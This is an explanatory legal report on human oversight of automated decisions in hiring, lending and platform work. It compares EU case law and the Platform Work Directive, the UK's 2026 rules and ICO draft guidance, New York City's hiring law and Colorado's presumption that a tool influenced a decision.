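Uber could argue that it has to suspend suspected fraudsters faster than people can read their files. That is plausible for a stolen account, where every minute may cost somebody money, but much less so when a driver's rating has been falling for months, since a person could easily read the file before Uber closes the account.

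If a company relies on contract or consent to justify an automated deactivation, a later appeal to a human could satisfy part of its duty to let the driver contest the decision. The appeal doesn't turn the original decision into a human one, so Uber's present appeals process would not by itself have made its old deactivations lawful. A company may base solely automated decisions on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law, and it needs suitable safeguards.

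The UK has moved away from this model, and since February 2026 has allowed most significant automated decisions subject to safeguards.

### Scores from another company

The SCHUFA ruling extended Article 22 to a credit agency whose score a lender "draws strongly" on. The German court had told the Court of Justice that a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

The same reasoning could apply to a delivery company that buys fraud scores from a software supplier. Suppose the supplier scores each courier from 0 to 100, and a manager at the delivery company dismisses those who score above 90, keeping only two out of 500. The supplier can't easily say that it only provided information, because its score determined the outcome for the other 498. If the manager had kept 200 after reading their files, it would be much harder to say that the company drew strongly on the score.

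The Court gave no percentage. As with any override rate, a regulator would have to look at how the manager reached those decisions. A business that wants to keep its supplier outside Article 22 has to give its own staff other information about the person and the freedom to act on it.

### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice returned to automated credit checks in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she couldn't afford it. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

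The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles that it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The refused loan applicant with a score of 570, for example, could be told that she would have reached 610 without the two missed payments on her record, so she would know which entries to check.

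A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

An explanation under C-203/22 goes further than the Amsterdam rulings, which required factors and weights at an aggregate level. A driver who learns that detours count for 30% of a fraud score still doesn't know what he is accused of doing. But the explanation need not compare his treatment with other people's, so it may help him correct a mistake without revealing that the software flags drivers in one district twice as often as elsewhere.

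### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 set more specific rules for companies such as Uber. Its main rules on automated management apply to both employees and self-employed people who work through digital platforms. This matters for drivers because platforms often treat them as independent contractors.

Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The rule covers even short suspensions and has no exception for contracts or consent. In the example above, reviewing 288 flags a month at 20 minutes each would take 96 hours, well under one full-time job. Speed is the harder problem, because the platform would need someone on duty even at three in the morning to suspend a driver accused of assault.

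The directive also protects the staff who oversee automated systems. Platforms must have enough of these staff and ensure they have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing so. This protection directly addresses pressure like that alleged at UnitedHealth, where employees allegedly risked their jobs if they departed from the model's estimates. It would be harder to use against subtler pressure, such as a bonus for closing cases quickly.

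At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how decisions that their systems make or support affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must act to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it. This is system-level oversight, but a faulty fraud detector could run for up to two years between evaluations, so a platform would still need more frequent monitoring.

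After a decision, Article 11 gives workers several rights:

- They can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and talk to a contact person about it.
- They must receive written reasons for a suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect.
- They can ask the platform to review the decision, and it must give a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks.
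- If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, offer compensation.

The words "made or supported" address the gap that Metikoš identified, since a platform can't add a human to avoid explaining a decision. The interviewed Uber driver would have had a right to an explanation under this directive. But it doesn't settle how much work a human must do before a decision counts as theirs. A platform might still try to satisfy Article 10 with two hurried employees in Kraków, and a court would again have to ask whether they had the time, skill and authority to disagree.

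Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, drivers there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so protection varies by country. Before the EU adopted the directive, James Farrar of the drivers' union warned in the ADCU statement that it would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments took enforcement seriously. His worry is reasonable given Uber's record with the Amsterdam courts.

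### A proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would specify when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also allow a company to rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

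That second change would matter most to firms like the lender. Under the present guidelines, the lender has to explain why it can't reasonably let an officer decide on loans. Under the proposal, having an officer who could decide would no longer count against automation, though refused applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards. This would save staff time and might reduce the temptation to employ token reviewers. It would also mean that human judgement came only after a refusal and benefited only the people who complained.

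The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, would both have to approve the change. In October 2026 Rijo still described the original article as the law in force. Even if the proposal passes, platforms would have to follow the stricter rule on suspensions in the Platform Work Directive.

The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same subject in parallel. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example of a significant automated decision. The authorities could ask employers for the evidence that Uber lacked in Amsterdam, such as who reviewed each rejection, what they knew about the applicant and how often they disagreed with the software. Inspections may be especially useful in hiring because rejected applicants,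 unlike drivers locked out of an app, often do not know that software was involved.

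## The UK data protection regulator's guidance on human involvement

Until early 2026, the UK's Article 22 was much the same as the EU's, with the same exceptions for consent, contracts and legal authorisation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Firms may now fully automate most significant decisions if they give the people affected four safeguards. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions.

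A firm doesn't owe these safeguards if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, so it needs to know what counts as "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is one of the most detailed attempts by any regulator to explain the term.

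### The four safeguards

When a firm makes a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, it must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations, which means putting their side and adding facts the firm may have missed
- let them obtain human intervention, the law's term for human review
- let them contest the decision

Most of these safeguards existed under the old article. The main differences are that most firms no longer have to fit one of its exceptions, and that they must explain each decision to the person.

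The rules are stricter for sensitive data. A firm can base a solely automated decision on such data only if the person has given explicit consent, or if the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law and there is a substantial public interest in it. In earlier audits of recruitment software, the regulator found tools that guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names, according to the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). If a tool used a guess about ethnicity in its scores, the stricter rule could apply even though no candidate had stated their ethnicity, and the employer could break it without noticing.

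The new law also gives firms less reason to use token reviewers. In the EU, having an officer who counts as involved can exempt a lender from a ban on solely automated decisions, whereas in the UK it exempts the lender only from the safeguards for such decisions. A British lender could therefore automate its refusals openly and have its officers spend their time on the cases that applicants dispute.

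### Fixed rules and decisions

The safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM) apply only if a system makes a decision about someone. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the draft's chapter on scope, says that a decision involves some evaluation of personal information, not just applying a rule that a person has already set. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its system rejects the others, a human made the decision. But a lettings platform's software makes a decision itself when it evaluates someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks a lease.

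The lender's model resembles the lettings platform. A manager chose the cut-off of 600, but software evaluated the applicant's income, debts and repayment history and scored her below it. The software needn't be complicated or use AI.

Many employers start with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or holds a required qualification. In *Key findings*, its study of recruitment, the ICO says that rejecting people on their answers is not a decision in this sense, because the system only enforces a fixed rule. That seems reasonable for the right to work, but less so for qualifications. An engineer who trained abroad might have to answer "no" to a question about a British certificate, even though her own is just as good, and these articles would not entitle her to a review.

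The decision must also be significant. The ICO tells firms to consider the decision's effect on areas such as money, work, health, housing and education. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can count, but a video service's recommendations usually don't. If a decision might be serious for some people and trivial for others, a firm should give everyone the safeguards unless it can confidently tell the two groups apart.

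### What the person has to do

For a loan officer's involvement in a refusal to be meaningful, the ICO expects the officer to assess the case while this can still affect the result. The officer must have the discretion and authority to change the outcome, and enough training to understand the model's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. They must also take account of the data and factors behind the decision. The lender should keep a record of what the officer did.

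The officer has to meet these criteria in every case. Ad hoc spot checks aren't enough, because nobody looks at the files outside the sample. The officer must also review the case before the lender applies the decision. Helping to design the model doesn't count, since that happens long before anyone applies for a loan, and neither does typing an applicant's details into it. The ICO gives an example of solely automated decisions in which a bank's algorithm decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

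This rules out most uses of the "switch" that Baum and Laux describe, where a refusal goes out unless an officer stops it. The officer would have to assess every refusal before it went out, so the switch would save little work compared with requiring the officer to approve each one.

The ICO is more generous to employers in another example. A clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, though the manager doesn't ask the employee why she was late or whether the clock was working. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, by contrast, gave weight to whether Uber had contacted its drivers before dismissing them. The ICO's criteria don't include hearing from the person before the decision, although the person has a right to be heard afterwards if the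 decision was solely automated.

The criteria cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, meaning the power to change the outcome and enough knowledge to see a problem. They omit workload and pressure from managers. An officer with full authority and good training but only 90 seconds per file could meet the criteria on a careless reading, and so could a clinician whose employer punishes disagreement with a model. The ICO says its list is not exhaustive, so it could still object to both arrangements. The ICO would help firms by stating this in the final guidance.

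The regulator considered going further in its impact assessment. One option was to describe different stages of automation, say which involve people meaningfully, and broadly review technical measures that might help firms comply. The regulator rated this option highly for public trust and managing risk, but rejected it as too slow and demanding for itself and for smaller firms.

### Review at the person's request

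After a solely automated refusal, the lender has to give the applicant enough information to decide whether to challenge it. Repeating the privacy notice is not enough. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the safeguards chapter of the ICO's draft guidance, says that someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. An applicant whose record included a namesake's missed payments could then point out the mistake.

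The ICO's requirements for the reviewer are close to those in the EU guidelines, but also include training on the system's limits and on bias. The lender must act on a request for human review within a month, or within three months if the case is complex or the applicant has made several requests. Spot checks do not meet the duty to review decisions on request, because any applicant who asks has a right to a review.

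The ICO also wants firms to monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. This sensibly links individual complaints to oversight of the whole system, but as with Cigna's appeals, a low number of reversals would be little reassurance.

### A draft without a final version

The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until 29 May. It had planned to publish the final guidance in spring 2026 but later moved the date to the summer. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's work with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Six weeks later, the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as "forthcoming". Firms have therefore had to apply the new articles since February without final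 guidance, and they can't yet tell which comments will change the text.

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in 2027. Unlike with ordinary guidance, courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and the regulator will have to consider it when enforcing the law. The maximum fine for breaking the underlying rules is already £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

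### Employers who thought they were only getting advice

Between March 2025 and January 2026 the regulator, the ICO, talked to more than 30 employers (37, according to Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment*) about how they use automation in hiring. It published the results in *Recruitment rewired*, alongside the draft. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or study what happened to their candidates. Firms that volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than average, which makes the findings more worrying.

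Most of the employers believed that their software only supported decisions. It typically scored each candidate's suitability, and a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the study, concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions, because managers were unlikely to open low-scoring candidates' applications.

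The ICO gives the example of a hiring tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review everyone, but reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red candidates, who most need a careful review, before rejecting them. These rejections are solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A single hiring round can therefore include both decisions that are solely automated and decisions that are not.

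Because these employers didn't think they were automating decisions, they hadn't put the legal safeguards in place. Most of the privacy information the ICO read was too vague to tell candidates what was happening. Many employers hadn't fully assessed whether their results were biased, although a few did so regularly. However, many already had a general procedure for contesting a hiring decision and having a person review it.

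The ICO says employers can either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. It also expects them to test for bias, including through monthly reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. *AI Is Reading Your CV and Rejecting You in UK* reports that the regulator wrote to 16 named organisations after publishing its study. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) advises employers to treat the study as a strong signal that enforcement may follow.

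### The estimated costs and savings

The draft impact assessment estimates that reading the guidance would cost each organisation £111. The ICO assumed that a manager whose time costs £35 an hour would read 14,184 words at 75 words a minute, or for about three hours and ten minutes. It estimated that 44,000 British businesses use automated decision-making. If one manager at each business read the guidance once, the total would be about £4.9 million. The ICO calls £111 a lower bound because several teams at a large company would need to read the guidance.

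The assessment lists as a benefit a saving of £4.7 million a year from a 20% cut in businesses' legal costs. But according to a footnote, this figure comes from the government's assessment of the 2025 Act, and the savings arise from the Act, not the guidance. The ICO expects its guidance to save firms some legal advice too, but gives no separate figure for this or for the main benefit it expects, which is less harm to people from bad decisions. Its conclusion that the guidance will do more good than harm is plausible, but rests mostly on judgement.

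The figure of 44,000 is also doubtful. It comes from a survey in which 1% of businesses said they used automated decision-making. The assessment suggests the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment study gives good reason to doubt this, since most of the employers in it were wrong about their own involvement. Firms that don't know they are automating decisions would be missing from the 44,000, even though they have the most to learn from the guidance.

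The same doubt applies to the assessment's evidence on oversight. In a government survey of firms that use AI, 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO uses these figures to show that practice varies widely. But the figures are self-reported, and an employer whose manager glances at the red candidates might honestly answer that it checks.

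### Objections from business and from privacy critics

Lawyers who advise companies have been fairly mild in their criticism of the draft. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls it "relatively dense", which is perhaps unsurprising given how much detail Parliament added to the law. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* welcomes the clearer definitions but notes that strict rules remain for sensitive data. The ICO concedes in the impact assessment that smaller organisations may find it hard to adapt.

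A more serious objection for businesses is that involving someone in every decision defeats the purpose of the software. In one of the study's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 833 hours, or about five months' work for one person. The ICO accepts that employers buy these tools to reduce human labour, and says they don't have to involve a person if they provide the safeguards instead. Enterprise Times quotes William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, as saying that such protection for jobseekers is "foundational to public trust".

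That answer depends on people being able to use the safeguards. The ICO has described the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. If an employer ignores a challenge, the obvious next step is to complain to the ICO. But Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that in June 2026 critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints, threatened it with legal action and compared its new method of sorting complaints to a "digital bin".

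Their complaint was about enforcement in general, not the draft, but it matters more under the new law than under the old one. A right of challenge, unlike a ban, helps only those who use it, and a rejected job applicant who is busy with other applications may not. Paul Arnold, the chief executive of the new Information Commission, has promised to hold organisations to account when they don't respect people's rights, but this leaves open how many individual complaints the Commission will investigate.

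### Who rejected the other 480?

Suppose 500 people apply for a job. Software ranks the applicants by scoring their answers to written questions. The recruiter opens the top 20 applications, reads the answers and CVs, and invites eight people to interview. The 480 applicants ranked below the top 20 get a rejection email.

If the recruiter is properly trained and free to disagree with the ranking, a person has taken a meaningful part in the decisions about the top 20. On the draft's tests, all 480 rejections are solely automated, even if the recruiter scrolls through the names before clicking "reject all". The employer might argue that the recruiter also decided these cases by choosing to stop at 20. That choice is human, like choosing which payment cards to accept, but the software determined who fell below the cutoff by evaluating everyone's answers.

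The employer is still responsible for these decisions. Arnold & Porter stress that buying a tool from another company doesn't transfer that responsibility to the supplier. The employer therefore has to tell each of the 480 what counted against them, and give them a way to respond and get a human review.

Reviewing rejections only when applicants ask may take much less staff time than reading all the rejected applications. At five minutes each, reading 480 applications takes 40 hours. If each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews would take that long only if 120 people, a quarter of those rejected, asked for one. If 5% asked, the share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal, the reviews would take eight hours. An employer that only wants to save money will probably choose automation with safeguards, which the law now allows.

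A review may also come too late, because the employer has a month to respond and may have filled the job by then. Even if the review is quick, the recruiter may decide that the person in 85th place deserved an interview after all the interview slots have been taken. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, so the employer should keep a slot or two free until most review requests have arrived.

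The employer could instead read a random 50 of the 480. This wouldn't count as human involvement in the other 430 decisions, but it would show how well the ranking works. If five of the 50 deserved an interview, then probably about 4% to 21% of the 480 did, or roughly 20 to 100 people. The employer would then know it had a serious problem, even if nobody had complained.

For an employer that wants a person involved in all 500 decisions, the ICO's study describes a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, has access to other material such as CVs, and then decides. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. However, the recruiter sees the ranking first, and automation bias could lead them to read the application ranked 400th less generously than the one ranked fourth. Colorado's rules address this problem with a presumption about scores that a reviewer has seen.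 A British employer could hide the ranking until the recruiter had made a first judgement, but the ranking would then save very little time.

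## Colorado's rules on proving human review

Many laws on AI-informed decisions stop applying once a person plays a large enough part, and the firm is usually the first to judge whether that has happened. Most of the British employers who talked to the ICO had misjudged it, and New York City has had similar trouble with its law on hiring software. Colorado's new rules instead presume that software influenced a decision if the decision maker saw its output, and the firm has to produce evidence to show otherwise.

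### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

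An employer whose recruiter considers a score, a CV and an interview can therefore say that the interview counts most. It then needs no audit and doesn't have to explain its reasoning to anyone. Outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that is breaking the law or one that uses no software.

Lucas Wright and colleagues ran into this problem in *Null Compliance*, their 2024 study of the law. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required material and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer whose audit had poor results would also have had a good reason to decide that the law didn't apply to it.

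The city did little to detect non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Complaints were unlikely to reveal much, because a rejected candidate who gets no notice may not know that software scored her. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

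### When an output counts as an influence

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) on 14 May 2026. It replaced a 2024 act that never took effect, removing that act's legal defence for firms that followed a recognised risk framework. The new act covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, with some large exceptions.

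The act applies when an AI output "materially influences" such a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that a tool can meet this standard even if it only guides or assists a human decision maker.

Colorado's test is much wider than New York's, but it is hard for an outsider to apply. When a loan officer sees a score of 570 and refuses the applicant, the score may have decided the outcome or made no difference, and perhaps only the officer knows which. The act therefore allowed the state's attorney general to write presumptions and examples.

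Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main one. If a tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person, and the firm reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision.

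The presumption concerns only whether the act applies, not whether the decision was wrong or discriminatory. Unless the lender can rebut it, the lender has to tell applicants that it uses the model, explain the model's role to those it refuses, and let them ask for human review. As in the UK, a firm that involves people properly before a decision avoids duties afterwards, but in Colorado it needs evidence that it did.

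### Evidence that a person decided

According to Staney, the rules list several kinds of evidence that can help to rebut the presumption:

- The person deciding independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- They had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- The firm made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

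The time requirement is the most useful addition. The ICO's draft criteria and the American state laws on health insurance denials both leave it out. It doesn't specify a number of minutes, but a firm whose records showed 1.2 seconds per file would find it very hard to satisfy. Uber's two reviewers in Kraków might have had the required authority, but Uber couldn't show the Amsterdam court what they had considered or what they knew.

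The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The rules still presume that the score materially influenced the decision, because the manager saw it while deciding. The manager can probably rebut this presumption "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". Interview notes and comments on the work samples would be obvious records to keep.

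In the second version, the manager hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else. The employer then has nothing to rebut the presumption with, even if the manager was free to choose somebody else or the top candidate was the best.

Most hiring falls somewhere between the two. If a recruiter reads the top 20 of 500 applications and rejects the other 480 unread, the recruiter's notes might rebut the presumption for the 20. The employer should treat the act as covering the other 480 rejections, because nobody reviewed those applications and there are no notes on them. The ICO's draft leads to the same result.

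Evidence that managers sometimes departed from the software's recommendations needs more care. If a manager hired a candidate whom the software recommended rejecting, the software didn't determine that result, but the hire shows little about the candidates whom the manager rejected in line with the software's advice. An employer could also manufacture such evidence by having managers depart from the ranking now and then, which might make their decisions worse. Departures are more convincing when the manager recorded a reason at the time, based on something in the candidate's file.

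Evidence that a person did real work also doesn't establish whether the output affected the outcome, which is the act's test. In the JRC's experiment, recruiters and bankers rejected much of the AI's advice, but the discriminatory version still made them less likely to choose Italian applicants. An employer whose recruiters behaved this way could have excellent records of independent review and might escape the act, although its software had changed who got hired. A manager who writes down a judgement before seeing the score would have much stronger evidence, but the example in the rules doesn't require this.

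### Decisions outside the act

Colorado's act would probably not have covered most of the decisions in the Cigna, UnitedHealth and Uber cases. Except in employment matters, nearly all of the act exempts health insurers and other organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Its employment rules apply to work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a driver working as an independent contractor would have difficulty using them. The act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and this exclusion might cover software that flags suspicious detours.

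Some of these exemptions have a reasonable purpose, such as sparing an insurer from having to follow two sets of rules. But they mean that the strictest test of human involvement in any American state applies mainly to hiring, lending, housing and education. The test clearly applies to the lender in the running example.

### Review after a refusal

When a covered tool influences a refusal, the lender must send the applicant a disclosure within 30 days. The disclosure must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how the applicant can get more information, correct their data and ask for a human review. The adopted rules give the lender 15 days to answer a request for more information. The lender must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days.

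These periods can add up. Suppose the lender refuses a loan on 1 March and sends the disclosure on the last permitted day, 31 March. The applicant asks for more information at once and receives it on 15 April. She then asks for a review, which the lender completes on 30 May, 90 days after the refusal. She could save 15 days by asking for the review as soon as the disclosure arrives, but she would not know exactly what to challenge. After 90 days, a house seller may have found another buyer, and an employer will usually have filled the job.

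She can correct a factual mistake, such as missed payments by someone with the same name. She can't demand a correction of the score itself, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. She therefore depends on the reviewer to notice that her score of 570 is worthless because it is based on someone else's missed payments.

Under the act, the reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and training in how to review it. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which for a loan would include payslips and bank statements. They also need enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its important limitations, the categories of data it uses and the principal factors behind its output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output".

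That last condition effectively bans automation bias, but the ban is hard to enforce. The reviewer may well know the AI system's score, and even very experienced radiologists often followed bad suggestions from an AI system. The act also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision. A lender would be wise to use a different officer, since most people dislike finding their own mistakes.

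The lender may have trouble getting the information its reviewer needs. Developers must tell their customers the tool's known limitations and, "where applicable", give them instructions for monitoring and human review, but they can protect trade secrets. In August, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), by the law firm Fisher Phillips, warned employers that under the first draft of the rules, a tool would be unusable in Colorado if its supplier couldn't give the principal reasons behind an individual output.

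### No help from AI

Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the human review. This prevents the lender from running the application through a second model and having an officer sign the result, which would amount to a second automated refusal. It also keeps some officers in practice at assessing files without a score.

The bar has a drawback, because AI can help people find things they would otherwise miss, as the Swedish breast cancer trial showed. An officer with a 200-page file might overlook the one bank statement that matters. It may also be unclear whether a reviewer can use software to translate a document. The act's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or translate information, which is an argument for allowing them, but a cautious lender might avoid them anyway. On the whole, the bar seems sensible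 for a review meant to provide a second, independent judgement, provided the attorney general doesn't apply it to every piece of office software.

### "Commercially reasonable" review

The firm has to offer the applicant a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. The attorney general's August draft addressed the phrase in a separate provision, which SIFMA (2026), the trade association for American securities firms, supported.

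Suppose the lender refuses 4,000 applicants a month and 5% of them ask for a review. At 20 minutes each, the 200 reviews would take about 67 hours, less than half of one full-time job. A lender of that size would find it hard to call this unreasonable. If half of the refused applicants asked, the reviews would take about 667 hours, or about four full-time staff, and the lender would have a stronger argument.

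That creates an awkward incentive, because a model that wrongly refuses many people is likely to produce many requests. A lender shouldn't be able to avoid reviews because its model is bad. One way to prevent this is to compare the cost of the reviews with what the lender saves by using the model, and treat a surge in requests as a reason to examine the model. A landlord with six flats and one part-time employee would have a better case for doing less, especially since the act has no general exemption for small firms.

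### What business groups objected to

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, accepted that firms could rebut the presumption but thought it covered too much. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) set out the Chamber's position for the public hearing on 26 October. The interim draft of 6 October applied the presumption when the decision maker had reviewed an output and the decision was "consistent with the outcome" that the output suggested. Crenshaw argued that this test confused correlation with causation and that it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", because a trained reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons.

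If a model and an officer each get 95% of yes-or-no decisions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree about 90% of the time even if neither influences the other. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that the officer followed the model.

A presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the firm is much better placed to do that than the applicant or the attorney general because it knows what the officer opened and for how long. In the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, the main test no longer seems to include the condition about consistency. This change does little for the Chamber, because an output that the manager rejected can now trigger the presumption too, and the employer has to point to the disagreement as evidence in its favour.

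In earlier comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for objective signs that a person was meaningfully involved, and suggested the authority to review relevant information, consider other factors, and approve, modify or reject a recommendation. Under the adopted rules, evidence of what the person did also counts, in addition to what they were allowed to do. This is a much better test, because Cigna's doctors were presumably free to open the patients' files and so could have passed a test based on authority alone.

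Crenshaw's letter also says that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the interim draft went further. The letter omits several parts of the act's definition, including primary evidence, the ban on defaulting to the tool's output, and information about how the tool works. The draft may still have been more prescriptive than the act, but the difference was smaller than the letter suggests.

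The Chamber also wanted the act to fully exempt simple cut-offs that people set in advance. It opposed giving applicants their actual scores, which it said could help people figure out how a company's model works. It also objected to making firms name every source of personal data, down to individual data brokers, because a firm may not know where its suppliers got their information.

Lenders were particularly worried about having enough time to prepare. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, warned in September that firms might have two months or less between the final requirements and the start date to find qualified reviewers, train them, give them access to primary evidence and set up a way to track their work. Colorado adopted the rules 43 days before the act took effect.

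The attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. The Chamber replied that such a statement isn't binding, and asked for at least 12 months after publication, a grace period or staged deadlines. The request is fair for the review process, which takes time to do well, but less persuasive for the basic notices, because the act had already set out their main contents in May.

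### What privacy and consumer groups wanted

In joint comments, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step but wanted stronger ones, saying that firms could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

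Business groups thought the same draft went well beyond the act. Both criticisms can be partly right, because the presumption covers many tools, as the Chamber said, but a firm with good paperwork can still avoid the duties that follow.

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who studies how people challenge automated decisions, made more detailed suggestions, which Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises. Telling a rejected applicant that the employer considered "employment information" gives her nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record or question how the employer counted.

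Thornhill also asked for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for the human decision maker's considerations to be recorded at the time. The protection would help with the 90-day problem, for example if an employer had to keep a vacancy open for a short period. The records would make the rebuttal evidence more reliable, because a manager who reconstructs a review six months later may sincerely remember doing more than they did.

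### The position in December 2026

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions from that date. Staney wrote on 3 December that the attorney general had adopted the rules but that they were not yet final.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties on notice, records and review. A rejected applicant can't sue an employer for refusing her a review. She can still sue for discrimination under other laws, and a firm can't defend itself against such a suit by showing that it complied with this act. If the attorney general thinks a firm can fix a violation, the firm gets 60 days to do so before any enforcement action. The attorney general can skip this cure period if the firm knowingly or repeatedly broke the law. The cure provisions expire at the start of 2030.

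A cure period works well for a missing notice but poorly for a missing review, because the firm can review the file 60 days later but can't restore the applicant's chance at the job. Firms must keep, for three years, the records they need to show compliance, which should at least let the attorney general check old decisions.

Colorado's presumption will matter only if somebody asks firms for the evidence. For the financial year to June 2027, the legislature gave the Department of Law an extra $46,190 for the act, assuming it would need another two-fifths of a full-time employee. The department can also use its existing staff, but New York's experience suggests that a law of this kind achieves little if the enforcer waits for complaints.

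A lawsuit may also delay enforcement. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Colorado's 2024 act in federal court, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April 2026. According to the National Law Review, xAI and the attorney general jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, and it agreed on 27 April. Staney says the order is still in place and will last until two weeks after the judge rules.

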